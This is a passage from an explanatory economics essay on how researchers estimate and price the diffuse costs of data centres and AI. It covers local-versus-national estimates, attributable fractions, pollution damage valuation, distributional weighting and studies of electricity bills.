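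Two studies of data centres ran such checks and got different answers. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* used historical fibre routes and access points, combined with the growth of large facilities outside the United States, as its instrument. The instrument did not systematically predict how counties fared before the modern expansion of data centres, but it predicted more jobs, payroll and businesses afterwards. This is encouraging, but the check can't rule out that the same routes began to attract other online firms in the same years.

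Bahar and Wright used an instrument that combined the presence of high-voltage substations, which a large data centre needs nearby, with national growth in data-centre capacity. The estimated coefficient for total employment was 0.165. But the coefficients were 0.31 for manufacturing and 0.41 for finance, neither of which a data centre would plausibly affect. Counties with big substations were evidently growing for other reasons, so Bahar and Wright kept the instrument only as a rough check on the direction of the effect.

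### The missing intercept

In the table of bills above, both groups paid $15 more, and the calculation treated that $15 as background. Suppose that data centres caused it. They buy so much power that the wholesale price rises for everyone in the regional market, including people a hundred miles from the nearest one. Each household's bill is then

bill = usual bill + $2 if a data centre is near + $15 for everyone in the market

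The true effect is $17 for nearby households and $15 for distant ones. Subtracting one from the other gives $2, because the $15 common to both cancels out. A larger sample would only make the estimate of the $2 more precise.

Economists call this the missing-intercept problem, after the constant term in a regression. As Truth on the Market's *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (2025) explains, a regression across places identifies the slope, meaning how much worse things are where exposure is higher. Whatever happened to everybody goes into the constant or into the adjustment for each year. The correct sums are:

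effect on the exposed = measured difference + effect on the unexposed

average effect = (share exposed × measured difference) + effect on the unexposed

If 100,000 of a million households live near a data centre, the average effect is 0.1 × $2 + $15 = $15.20 a month. An analyst who left out the $15 would report an average of 20 cents.

The error can also reverse the sign of the estimate. In the toy state, the 20,000 exposed households paid $30 more and everyone else saved $1, so the measured difference is $31. Spreading that difference over all households in the state gives an average rise of 62 cents, but the average bill actually fell by 38 cents.

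Spillovers between neighbouring places cause a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose a data centre hires 100 people away from the next county. One county is up 100 and the other down 100, so the comparison shows a gain of 200 jobs when the region has gained none. Bahar and Wright looked for such losses in counties next to the hosts of large cloud companies' data centres. Those counties didn't lose jobs, and had up to 1.4 per cent more for a few years. Bahar and Wright also repeated the analysis for commuting zones, groups of counties where people live and work, and found a gain of 1.7 per cent. The average zone in the study had more than twice as many jobs as the average host county, so 1.7 per cent of a zone is nearly as many jobs as 4.2 per cent of a county. That suggests the gains didn't come mainly from neighbouring counties. They could still have come from further away, which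 Bahar and Wright say their tests can't detect.

Finding the $15 requires another source of information. An analyst can compare whole markets, but the country has only a handful of regional power markets, so even a million bills provide only a handful of observations. The analyst can also rerun a market's price calculation without the data centres' demand, but the result is only as accurate as the model of the market.

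Macroeconomists have worked on the general problem for years. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) describes studies of inflation that compare US states because the central bank sets one interest rate for all of them, so its response cancels out of the comparison. Such comparisons are useful for some questions, but the paper cites Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson's warning that turning regional results into national ones usually requires a complete model of how markets adjust to one another.

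Some researchers try to avoid building the whole model. *The Missing Intercept* (Wolf, 2023) sets out conditions under which the economy responds to extra private spending just as it responds to extra government spending. National evidence on government spending can then supply the missing term. If an extra government dollar raises output by about a dollar, as many estimates suggest, the missing term for a policy like the 2008 US tax rebates is close to zero. *Estimating the Missing Intercept* (Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman, 2025) proposes a statistical method that estimates local and national effects together. Both approaches were developed for questions about spending and wealth, so anyone applying them to electricity prices would have to justify the assumptions again for that use.

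### Chinese imports and industrial robots

Two well-known studies of American jobs show what it takes to get from local estimates to a national total. Both compare 722 commuting zones and measure each zone's exposure by the industries it had specialised in.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) studied how competition from Chinese imports affected American manufacturing between 1990 and 2007 in *The China Syndrome*. American demand can also increase imports, so they used Chinese sales to other rich countries as an instrument. They found little sign that commuting zones that later faced heavy competition were already losing factory jobs faster in the 1970s and 1980s.

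Their estimate was that an extra $1,000 of imports per worker lowered manufacturing employment by 0.596 percentage points of the working-age population. They multiplied this by the national rise in imports:

| | 1990–2000 | 2000–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in Chinese imports per worker | $1,140 | $1,839 |
| Implied fall in manufacturing employment | 0.68 points | 1.10 points |
| Actual fall | 2.07 points | 2.00 points |
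| Share explained | 33% | 55% |

Over the whole period the share is 44 per cent. Only about half the variation in import exposure came from changes in China rather than American demand, so Autor and colleagues also give a more cautious figure of 21 per cent, or about 1.53 million workers.

The multiplication is valid only if the effect on unexposed zones is zero. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that they assume imports lowered the absolute level of manufacturing employment and didn't just move it between zones. In their model, balanced trade could leave national demand for labour unchanged, because places that export to China would gain what import-competing places lose. They argue that the gains didn't fully offset the losses, because the United States ran a large trade deficit and imports from China grew much faster than exports to it.

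The argument is reasonable, but the local data can't confirm it. If cheaper parts and new export orders had added half a point of manufacturing employment in every zone, the local estimates would be the same, but the implied fall over the period would be 1.28 points instead of 1.78, and the share explained would drop from 44 to 31 per cent. The 1.78 figure could also be too small, if laid-off workers bought less from factories across the country.

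Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, didn't assume the missing term was zero. They used robot adoption in five European countries as their instrument and checked that the most exposed zones were not already on a different path before 1990. They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77 per cent, compared with a zone with no exposure to robots.

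But robots also help people elsewhere. A car plant with robots sells cheaper cars and sends profits to shareholders in every state. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's equations, these benefits are the same size for zones with and without robots, so they drop out of the comparison, as the $15 did. The two economists add them back with a model of trade between zones. With the benefits included, they estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered national employment by 0.2 points and wages by 0.42 per cent. Each robot eliminated about 3.3 jobs across the country, compared with about 6 in the zone where it was installed.

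The missing term was therefore about 0.19 points, nearly half the local effect. Its size depends on the model, which assumes, among other things, that tradable goods cost nothing to ship and that capital moves freely. The local estimate doesn't depend on the model, but a reader who rejects the model has no other national figure to replace 0.2. Studies that compare jobs more and less exposed to AI also need a model to get from their comparisons to a national figure.

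### How many of the cases does the exposure explain?

When the harm is a yes-or-no event, such as losing a job, epidemiologists have a standard way to turn a local effect into a share of the total. They start from the relative risk (RR), which is the rate of harm among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. The population attributable fraction is the share of all cases that would disappear if the exposure did. *Diabetes and tuberculosis* gives the usual formula, where *p* is the proportion of people exposed:

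*p*(RR − 1) ÷ [1 + *p*(RR − 1)]

Suppose that 5 per cent of workers are in jobs that AI has partly taken over, and that they are 1.5 times as likely as others to be out of work at some point in the year. The fraction is

0.05 × 0.5 ÷ (1 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.025 ÷ 1.025 = 2.4 per cent

Suppose 500 of 10,000 workers are exposed to AI. If 10 per cent of the 9,500 unexposed workers lose work, that makes 950 cases. If 15 per cent of the exposed workers lose work, that makes another 75 cases, when there would have been 50 without the exposure. AI therefore accounts for 25 of the 1,025 cases.

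The same 25 cases are a third of the 75 job losses among exposed workers. *Comparison of methods for calculating the health costs of endocrine disrupters* distinguishes the two measures, and many arguments start because people confuse them. A union that says AI caused 33 per cent of its exposed members' job losses and a labour ministry that says AI caused 2.4 per cent of all job losses can both be right. Neither figure can be used to identify the 25 people, since 50 of the 75 would have lost their jobs anyway.

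The formula's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the relative risk. Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction*, examine how the formula goes wrong under confounding, when a third factor affects both the exposure and the harm. If firms bring in AI mainly when they are already in trouble, more of their workers would have lost their jobs anyway, and AI did not cause some of the 25.

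Spillovers are a bigger problem for diffuse harms. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* gives the fraction as the rate in the whole population minus the rate among unexposed people, divided by the rate in the whole population. This treats the unexposed rate as the rate everyone would have without the exposure. Suppose that displaced workers compete for everyone else's jobs, and that without AI the unexposed rate would have been 8 per cent instead of 10. There would then have been 800 cases in total, so AI accounts for 225 of the 1,025, or 22 per cent. The formula still gives 2.4 per cent, because it counts the 2 points that AI added to the unexposed rate (the missing intercept) as part of the baseline.

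### Rose's prevention paradox

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* uses alcohol as an example. Heavy drinkers face a much higher risk, but moderate drinkers account for most of the disease because there are many more of them.

The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. Take a million people, 5 per cent of whom would suffer some harm in a year without AI:

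| Group | People | Relative risk | Rate | Extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily exposed | 20,000 | 3 | 15% | 2,000 |
| Lightly exposed | 600,000 | 1.1 | 5.5% | 3,000 |

The lightly exposed group has more extra cases, but hardly anyone in it could notice them. A safeguard that removed the whole risk would help one in 10 heavily exposed people and one in 200 lightly exposed people. Rose called this the prevention paradox, in which a measure can do a great deal for a population while offering little to each participant. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* notes that public support for such measures may therefore be weak, and that attention and money tend to go to high-risk people instead.

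Small effects on lightly exposed people are also hard to detect. A researcher would need about 31,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the rate of harm from 5 to 5.5 per cent, compared with about 140 for a rise from 5 to 15 per cent.

The paradox holds only if small exposures do some harm. Researchers usually measure the risk in heavy users and then extrapolate to light users, which can lead them to count cases that don't exist. If a chatbot disturbs people's sleep only when they use it for more than three hours a day, a hundred million people who use it less add nothing to the total. The table's figure of 3,000 depends entirely on the relative risk of 1.1, which would be very hard to distinguish from a true value of 1.0, meaning no added risk.

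Rose also distinguished the question of why one person falls ill when another doesn't from the question of why one population has more illness than another. He observed that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing individuals would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because smoking would no longer distinguish the sick from the healthy. Information harms may become hard to measure for the same reason. Once nearly everybody reads machine-written pages, comparing readers can measure only the extra harm from reading more of them.

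## Putting a price on the harm and showing who bears it

Once investigators have separated AI's effect from other causes, they still have to compare early deaths, higher bills, nights of disturbed sleep and hours wasted on unreliable web pages, which are all measured in different units. Economists convert these harms into money so they can add them up and compare the total with the benefits. The choice of prices can more than double the total, and even a correct total doesn't show who was harmed.

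### Who should pay for the noise

The English economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic account of externalities in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). A firm that doesn't pay for the harm it does to others will do too much of whatever causes it. Pigou's remedy was a tax equal to the harm from one more unit of the activity. If generating a megawatt-hour (MWh) for a data centre does $100 of damage that the operator doesn't pay for, a tax of $100 per MWh makes the operator count the damage among its own costs.

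Ronald Coase objected in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the harm is reciprocal, because stopping the noise to protect the neighbours harms the operator. Suppose quieter fans cost $300,000 and 50 nearby households would together pay $500,000 to sleep properly. If the law gives the neighbours a right to quiet, the operator buys the fans. If the law lets the operator make noise, the neighbours can buy the fans for $200,000 less than quiet is worth to them. The street is quiet under either rule, but under the second the neighbours pay the $300,000.

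This works only if bargaining takes little time and money, as Coase knew. Fifty neighbours might manage it, but a million households can't negotiate over a dollar a month each, and each has a reason to let the others do the work. Dealing with diffuse harms therefore usually requires a tax, a rule or a court, and all three require an estimate of the damage.

### Losses that are somebody else's gain

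Illness and lost sleep are real damage, since nobody gains what the victim loses. A higher price, by contrast, benefits whoever receives it. A loss that reaches third parties only through changed prices is called a pecuniary externality.

For example, a household buys 900 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity a month at 10 cents per kWh. A data centre then bids the price up to 12 cents, so the household cuts back to 850 kWh and the data centre buys the other 50. For simplicity, the example assumes the power company's output is fixed.

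| | Monthly gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Household, on the 850 kWh it still buys | −$17.00 |
| Household, on the 50 kWh it gives up | −$0.50 |
| Power company, on all 900 kWh | +$18.00 |
| Data centre | $0 or more |
| Total | +$0.50 or more |

An economist who reports a small gain is right, because some power went to a buyer who valued it more. But the household is $17.50 a month worse off. In the toy state, the 980,000 households that save money could compensate the other 20,000 in full and still keep $380,000 a month between them. A change passes the usual efficiency test if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they don't.

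Cost-benefit analysis leaves transfers out of the total for the same reason. If a government cuts food benefits by $1 billion, taxpayers save what the recipients lose, and the two cancel. Lienke (2023), in *Justifying Redistributive Regulations*, points out that conventional analysis tests whether total benefits exceed total costs, but not whether the split is fair. A programme that only moves money always fails this test, because the cost of running it remains after the gains and losses cancel. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, quotes two tax-policy researchers, Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant, who argue that the analysis the White House requires gives little useful guidance on such rules.

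The two kinds of harm aren't always easy to separate. If a price rise leads a family to stop heating a bedroom and they fall ill, they have suffered real damage. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that price effects generally matter for efficiency when information is imperfect or some markets are missing. A bill can also go up for reasons other than a transfer. The $30 charge in the toy state pays for a substation, which uses up steel and labour, and regulators decide how much of that cost falls on households. Job losses can involve both kinds of harm. Some of a graduate's lost wages reappear as profits or lower prices, but hardly anyone gains from months of unwanted unemployment.

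### From a megawatt-hour to a death

Air pollution from power plants is the real damage that economists can price best. Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimates it for about 2,800 US data centres operating in 2025. The calculation has six steps:

1. Estimate the electricity. Muller takes the power that a site's computers draw, adds cooling and other overheads, and assumes that the site runs at 55 per cent of capacity. A site with 20 megawatts of computers and a 30 per cent overhead uses 20 × 1.3 × 8,760 hours × 0.55, or about 125,000 MWh a year.
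2. Estimate the emissions by multiplying the electricity by the average emissions per MWh of all the power plants in the site's grid region, including those that emit nothing.
3. Model the dispersion. Sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and other pollutants form fine particles, known as PM2.5, that can travel long distances. A model called AP4 estimates how much they raise the concentration in each county.
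4. Work out the exposure, using each county's population by age group.
5. Estimate the deaths.
6. Price each death at $10 million, and each ton of carbon dioxide at about $190.

The fifth step uses the formula

deaths = people × usual death rate × (1 − e^(−β × rise in PM2.5))

where β describes how strongly particles raise the risk of dying. Long-running studies of American adults supply it. If 10 extra micrograms of particles per cubic metre raise the death rate by 6 per cent, β is about 0.0058. Take a county where 10,000 adults die in a normal year. A rise of 0.01 micrograms would cause about 0.6 extra deaths, worth $5.8 million. No doctor or relative could identify that death as the data centre's doing.

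Muller's totals are about 250 terawatt-hours (TWh, or millions of MWh) of electricity, between 5 and 6 per cent of US generation, and $24.6 billion of damage. Climate damage accounts for $20.0 billion and local air pollution for $4.6 billion. At $10 million per death, the local pollution damage corresponds to about 460 early deaths a year. It averages about $14 per US resident, far too little to make bargaining worthwhile for anyone.

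About four-fifths of the $25 billion is climate damage, which falls on the whole world and mostly on people in the future. The rest falls on people downwind of power plants, who may live nowhere near a data centre. This split is easy to overlook. *Data centers are dealing hidden damage to environmental and public health* (Bove, 2026), for example, introduces the $25 billion as a cost to the health of Americans living near data centres.

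### What the $10 billion to $33 billion range depends on

The $10 million is the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own risk of dying by one in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists infer it from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs and from surveys. Muller uses the same figure for everyone. Critics object that pollution mostly kills older people, who lose fewer years of life, and that pricing each year of life lost would give a lower total. The evidence on whether older people would pay less to avoid a risk is mixed.

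The $190 is the social cost of carbon, the damage one more ton of carbon dioxide does over the centuries it affects the climate, converted to today's money. The conversion depends heavily on the discount rate, which sets how much less a future dollar counts. Damage of $100 a century from now is worth about $14 today at 2 per cent a year, but about $5 at 3 per cent. Muller takes both the $190 and an earlier estimate of $50 from the Biden administration. The lower discount rate behind the $190 explains much of the difference.

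Muller varies one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Total damage |
|---|---|
| Central case | $24.6 billion |
| Carbon at $50 a ton instead of $190 | $9.9 billion |
| Stronger link between particles and deaths | $30.7 billion |
| Sites running at 75 per cent of capacity instead of 55 | $33.6 billion |

The carbon price alone produces the bottom of the range. The stronger link between particles and deaths raises the local damage from $4.6 billion to about $10.7 billion. The range is not a confidence interval, and the true uncertainty is wider because two assumptions could be wrong at once. For example, the stronger link and the busier sites together would give about $42 billion.

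The damage estimate also depends on the choice of emission rate, which the published range doesn't cover. Muller uses regional averages, but a new data centre may increase output from gas and coal plants without changing output from nuclear plants. *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) uses marginal rates, which estimate the pollution from one more unit of demand. Its estimates of local damage run from $3.76 to $17.06 per MWh across 13 regions, while Muller's national average works out at about $18, higher than in any of those regions. But Muller's figures imply carbon emissions of about 0.42 tons per MWh, near the bottom of the paper's range of 0.41 to 0.67. So the two methods would probably disagree more about how much of the damage is local than about its total size.

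Pigou's tax should equal the marginal damage, but Muller's average damage gives a rough idea of how large the tax would be. That average is about $100 per MWh, compared with an average commercial electricity price of $134. In Virginia, the tax would nearly double the price.

AI's share of the damage is smaller than headlines about the total suggest. Muller attributes 15 per cent of data centres' electricity to AI, based on a 2025 report from the International Energy Agency. That comes to 38 TWh and $3.7 billion in damage, though AI's share of the electricity has probably grown since. By comparison, 121 cryptocurrency mines caused about a quarter of all the damage, or roughly $6 billion. Muller also compares the damage from AI with its possible benefits. If AI raises US output by 1 per cent, the damage equals about 1 per cent of the gain. If it raises output by only 0.1 per cent, the damage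 is about 12 per cent of the gain. The damage looks small by this measure, but the people who gain from higher output may not be the ones breathing the particles.

### Where the sites are and where the damage falls

Data centres in Virginia cause $4.3 billion of damage and those in Texas $3.2 billion, together 30 per cent of the total. These figures assign damage to the state where the electricity is used. Muller's county estimates, which show where people are harmed, put the most local damage in big cities such as Houston, Dallas and Chicago. Damage is significant even in Los Angeles and Boston, where particle levels rise only slightly, because so many people live there.

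State totals can be misleading. North Dakota's data centres cause $665 million of damage, over five times the $121 million that the data-processing industry adds to the state's output, but most of that damage happens outside the state.

A site that generates its own power is a different case, because it releases the pollution close to the people who live nearby. A study for the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group that campaigns on data centres in Virginia, estimated the health damage from one such site at $53 million to $99 million a year, according to Bove. Muller estimates the local air damage from all of Virginia's data centres at $869 million, but that estimate uses grid emission rates, so it could badly understate the harm from a site with its own gas turbines.

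People near the sites also put up with the noise, the traffic and the loss of land. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues matched about 5,100 existing and announced data centres to census tracts, which are areas of roughly 4,000 people:

| Census tracts | People per sq km | Median income | Poverty share | Non-Hispanic White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre opened 2010–2023 | 1,534 | $95,216 | 14% | 50% |
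| Data centre opened 2024–2025 | 610 | $112,908 | 9% | 55% |
| Data centre planned 2026–2030 | 383 | $91,608 | 11% | 60% |
| Tracts without one | about 2,080 | about $85,700 | 14% | 58% |

The paper concludes that data centres, unlike many other unwanted facilities, don't systematically go to poorer or less White areas. The income result is solid. The race result is weaker for past sites, because tracts where data centres opened between 2010 and 2023 had a White share 8 percentage points lower than other tracts, a statistically significant gap. The gap is reversed for planned sites. These figures are tract averages, so they don't show whether the households nearest a data centre are rich or poor, and the paper doesn't estimate who breathes the pollution.

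The clearest trend is towards rural sites. Planned sites are in tracts about a quarter as densely populated as those chosen from 2010 to 2023, and the rural share of the tracts' population has risen from 8 to 41 per cent. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues suggest that small rural governments may lack the lawyers and planners to negotiate good terms. If so, the bargaining Coase described will work least well in the places that most need it.

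Their other main result concerns growth in pollution. They split it into a scale effect, from using more electricity, and a composition effect, from moving to cleaner or dirtier grids. Take two grids that emit 0.4 and 0.6 tons per MWh. Data centres use 100 TWh, half on each, and emit 50 million tons. They then grow to 300 TWh with 60 per cent on the dirtier grid, and emit 156 million tons. Average emissions rose only from 0.50 to 0.52 tons per MWh, so

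scale = 200 TWh × 0.51 = 102 million tons

composition = 200 TWh (the average of 100 and 300) × 0.02 = 4 million tons

and scale accounts for 96 per cent of the growth. In the real data, for 2024 to 2030, it accounts for about 97 per cent. The figure assumes that developers build everything they have announced, which would use 2,086 TWh in 2030, more than three times a McKinsey forecast of 606. But the split depends on where the sites are, so it should roughly hold if developers build only a representative part.

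The 3 per cent figure doesn't support the inference by Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues that policies to steer data centres elsewhere would do little to cut pollution. It measures how much the developers' own choices of location add to the growth, which is weak evidence of what a deliberate policy could achieve. In the example, putting all 300 TWh on the cleaner grid would cut emissions by 23 per cent, from 156 to 120 million tons. Real regions differ by a factor of 4.5 in local damage per MWh, so steering could do a good deal for health if the cleaner grids had spare capacity.

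### Harms without a price

Quiet nights and trustworthy search results have no market price. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public projects, describes several ways to value such things.

House prices are one way to put a price on harm. If houses within earshot of a data centre sell for 3 per cent less than similar houses elsewhere, and the typical house costs $400,000, then buyers value the quiet at about $12,000 a house. The method fails if buyers visit at noon and the hum is worst at 3 a.m. It also fails if the data centre pushes prices up as well, for instance by paying taxes that improve the local school. It is nearly useless for information quality, because moving house doesn't change what people find online.

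Analysts can also infer a value from the time and money people spend. Someone who spends an extra 10 minutes a week checking doubtful pages loses almost 9 hours a year, or about $173 at $20 an hour. This method probably gives the best available figure for information harms, but it leaves out the worst cases. A reader who believes a false page spends no time checking it, and one who gives up looking spends less time than before, so the estimate includes no loss for either.

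Surveys can ask people what they would pay to avoid a harm. The UK government regards the answers as unreliable and advises using them only when there is no robust evidence from actual behaviour. Inaccurate information is hard to price this way because people can't value an error they haven't noticed. They would also have to value the accuracy of what their neighbours read, because a badly informed electorate affects everybody in it.

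Researchers using wellbeing valuation ask people to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, without mentioning the harm, and look for statistical links between the ratings and exposure to it. The method works for unemployment, which lowers satisfaction by more than the lost income can explain. But it fails for information quality, because hardly anyone is unexposed and a misinformed person may be content.

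When analysts can't defend any price for a harm, they can calculate a switching value, the size of the unpriced harm that would reverse the decision. Suppose a new search tool brings 50 million users $30 million a year in measurable benefits. If worse information costs the average user more than 60 cents a year, the tool does net harm. With time valued at $20 an hour, 60 cents is less than two minutes spent checking information. The calculation doesn't measure the harm, but it shows that a very small loss per user would outweigh the benefits.

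### Counting a poor household's dollar for more

A dollar matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. Distributional weights build this into the total by multiplying each group's gains and losses by

(reference income ÷ group's income)^elasticity

The elasticity sets how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. With a reference income of $80,000, a household on $25,000 gets these weights:

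| Elasticity | Weight on a dollar lost |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary cost-benefit analysis) | 1 |
| 1 | 3.2 |
| 1.3 (UK guidance) | 4.5 |
| 1.4 (US guidance of 2023) | 5.1 |

An elasticity of 1 treats equal percentage losses as equally bad. Weights can reverse a verdict. In the toy state, 20,000 households lose $600,000 a month and the rest gain $980,000. If the rest earn $80,000 and the elasticity is 1, the result depends on the losers' income:

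| Income of the 20,000 | Weight | Net result per month |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 2 | −$220,000 |
| $80,000 | 1 | +$380,000 |
| $100,000 | 0.8 | +$500,000 |

The project fails if the exposed households earn less than about $49,000. But weights can also make the losses of people living near a project count for less. The tracts that host data centres are richer than average, so weighting by tract income would slightly reduce the measured harm from noise.

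Supporters of distributional weighting argue that the unweighted total isn't neutral, because it gives the most influence to people with the most money to spend. *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective*, from the research group Equitable Growth, argues that many federal agencies could use weights to correct a bias against people with low incomes.

The traditional reply, as Lienke describes it, is that regulators should maximise total gains and leave Congress to redistribute them through taxes and benefits, which do so more efficiently. This is a strong argument against using electricity rules to reduce inequality in general. It is weaker for diffuse harms, since Congress is unlikely to pass a $360 tax credit for one utility's customers. Lienke also notes that Congress often leaves agencies to fill in the details of its transfer programmes, so an agency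 can't always defer to Congress on distribution.

Income weighting also faces practical objections. Analysts need to know the incomes of the people who finally bear a cost, who may not be the ones who first pay it. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) examines these data and modelling problems in the US guidance of 2023. Deaths need special care because richer people would pay more to avoid a risk, so valuing every life at $10 million already favours the poor compared with using what each person would pay. Applying income weights as well would count a death in a household on $25,000 as three to five times as bad as one in a household on $80,000, which few people would defend.

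Income weights also don't reflect how concentrated the losses are. If all million households in the toy state earn the same, every weight is 1, and the total is the same whether 20,000 households lose $30 each or 600,000 lose $1 each, so only a breakdown of the losses shows the difference.

### What governments do now

US practice on income weights has changed twice in three years. The White House budget office sets the rules for analysing federal regulations in Circular A-4. The November 2023 version allowed agencies to use income weights. Equitable Growth (2023) had supported the draft, arguing that it would give policymakers better information. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 until the office withdrew it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version.

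Dudley (2025), in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, welcomes the spirit of some of the 2023 updates but argues that others would have obscured a rule's effect on efficiency. Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, thinks regulatory analysis has lasted through very different presidencies because both parties could accept it as neutral. The quick reversal of the 2023 updates gives that view some support.

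The restored 2003 version tells agencies to describe separately who gains and who loses. Such a description would reveal the 20,000 households, but Equitable Growth's *Proposed update to federal cost-benefit analysis guidelines* says agencies rarely include one.

In January 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reported that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would stop calculating the economic value of better health when it sets pollution limits. An analysis that prices a company's compliance costs but not early deaths leaves those deaths out of its total. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, values the air-quality harm from repealing US standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion, on top of the lost climate benefits. Dirtier power plants would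 also raise the damage from every MWh that a data centre uses.

The UK government has moved the other way. Its 2026 guidance sets the elasticity at 1.3 and compares a group's median income, adjusted for household size, with the national median. A pound lost by a group on half the national median therefore counts about 2.5 times as much as a pound lost by a group at the median. Officials who use weights must show the unweighted figures beside the weighted ones. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomes the firmer push to use weights where relevant. The guidance doesn't require weights everywhere, and small effects on particular groups need only a description.

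British officials may also calculate separate totals for particular places, as long as they present the national figure alongside. They must generally assume that any job a project creates goes to someone leaving another job, so a town's new jobs usually add nothing to national employment. Under this guidance, officials in the toy state would report the state's saving of $380,000 a month next to the utility territory's loss of $600,000.

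## Electricity bills and data centres: one question at five scales

In the toy state, the average bill fell while bills in one utility's territory rose. Studies of real bills disagree similarly. Researchers comparing states, utilities, counties, ZIP codes and a whole power market have concluded that data centres cut household rates by 6 per cent, raised them by 2 per cent, had no clear effect, or added $9.3 billion to one region's costs in one year. These results conflict less than they seem to, because each comparison captures only some of the ways a data centre can change a bill.

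### What a household pays for

A US electricity bill mainly covers energy, capacity and wires. Energy is the power itself. Capacity is a payment to power plants for being available when demand peaks, whether or not they run. Wires are the long-distance transmission lines and the local distribution network.

The proportions vary by region and year. PJM Interconnection runs the wholesale market for all or parts of thirteen states, including New Jersey and Virginia. A typical household uses slightly less than one megawatt-hour (MWh) in a month. According to the *Market Monitor Report* (2025) by Monitoring Analytics, the market's independent monitor, an MWh in PJM cost $48.91 for energy, $19.13 for transmission and $3.78 for capacity from January to May 2025. Customers also pay for local distribution.

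How a state sets electricity prices also matters. In some states, one company owns the power plants and the wires, and regulators set its rates based on its costs. In others, utilities buy power in a wholesale market. The World Economic Forum (2025) points out that the first kind of company can hold household rates steady while charging a data centre for the costs it causes. That isn't possible for power bought in a market, where every customer faces the same price.

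New demand can push rates either way because much of the cost is fixed. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $500 million a year, sells 5 million MWh, and pays $40 per MWh for fuel and other running costs. It has to charge $500 million ÷ 5 million + $40 = $140 per MWh. Then a data centre starts buying another 1 million MWh a year:

| | Fixed costs | Sales | Price per MWh | Bill for 900 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
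| Before the data centre | $500 million | 5 million MWh | $140 | $126 |
| Existing plants and lines can cope | $500 million | 6 million MWh | $123 | $111 |
| New plants and lines cost $200 million a year | $700 million | 6 million MWh | $157 | $141 |

The price stays at $140 if the new equipment costs exactly $100 million a year. In general, a new customer lowers the average price if each extra MWh costs less to supply than the current average. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy (2026) similarly concludes that extra demand can lower unit costs where cheap supply is available and the grid has room, and can raise them where supply is tight or the utility has to build a lot.

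The table holds running costs at $40, but a large new customer can also require more expensive plants to run, which raises the price of every MWh. In the second row, the market price could rise by almost $17 before households were worse off.

### States: a fall of 6 per cent, or perhaps 3

The most optimistic result comes from *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026), which covers household rates in 48 states from 2015 to 2024. It estimates that data centre growth between 2019 and 2024 lowered rates by 6 per cent in the average customer's state.

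Developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap, so the three researchers used the length of highway planned for each state in the 1947 interstate plan as an instrument for data centres. Fibre-optic cables often follow highways and data centres follow the cables, so states with more planned highway tended to get more data centres. The method assumes that, after adjusting for population and economic output, the 1947 plan affects today's electricity prices only through data centres.

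The estimate depends heavily on the method. Multiplying each of the paper's coefficients by 1.6, its measure of how much data-centre capacity grew from 2019 to 2024, gives:

| Method | Coefficient | Implied change in rates, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple regression, each state against itself over time | −0.003 | −0.5% |
| Simple regression, states within a region | −0.001 | −0.2% |
| Highway instrument, 2015–2024 data | −0.035 | −5.6% |
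| Highway instrument, 2019–2024 data | −0.017 | −2.7% |

The headline figure applies an estimate from the whole decade to growth since 2019. The estimate from 2019 to 2024 alone implies a fall of less than 3 per cent. (The paper also describes the growth as 160 per cent, but 1.6 is a difference in logarithms, which is closer to a fivefold increase.)

The highway plan is a weak instrument over the full decade. Its F statistic, a common measure of strength for which values below 10 are a warning sign, was 7.9 for 2015–2024 and 21.6 for 2019–2024. Watten and colleagues used a confidence interval that remains valid with a weak instrument, and it excludes any rise in rates. The weakness therefore makes the size of the effect uncertain but doesn't by itself overturn the sign.

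That interval does not account for the possibility that the assumption about highways is wrong. Among states with similar populations, those with more planned highway are probably larger and more rural, both of which could affect the cost of power. A useful check would be whether the highway plan predicts electricity prices in the 1990s, when data centres used little power.

There are other reasons for caution. The plan never changes, so the researchers couldn't use it while also adjusting for each state's fixed characteristics. Instead, they compared states within 16 regions. California, Texas, Florida and New York each form a region of their own, so they contribute almost nothing to the estimate, and Virginia's only comparison states are North and South Carolina. An analysis of year-to-year changes found an effect of zero. Watten and colleagues suggest that the benefit takes time to appear,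 but the result is also consistent with no benefit.

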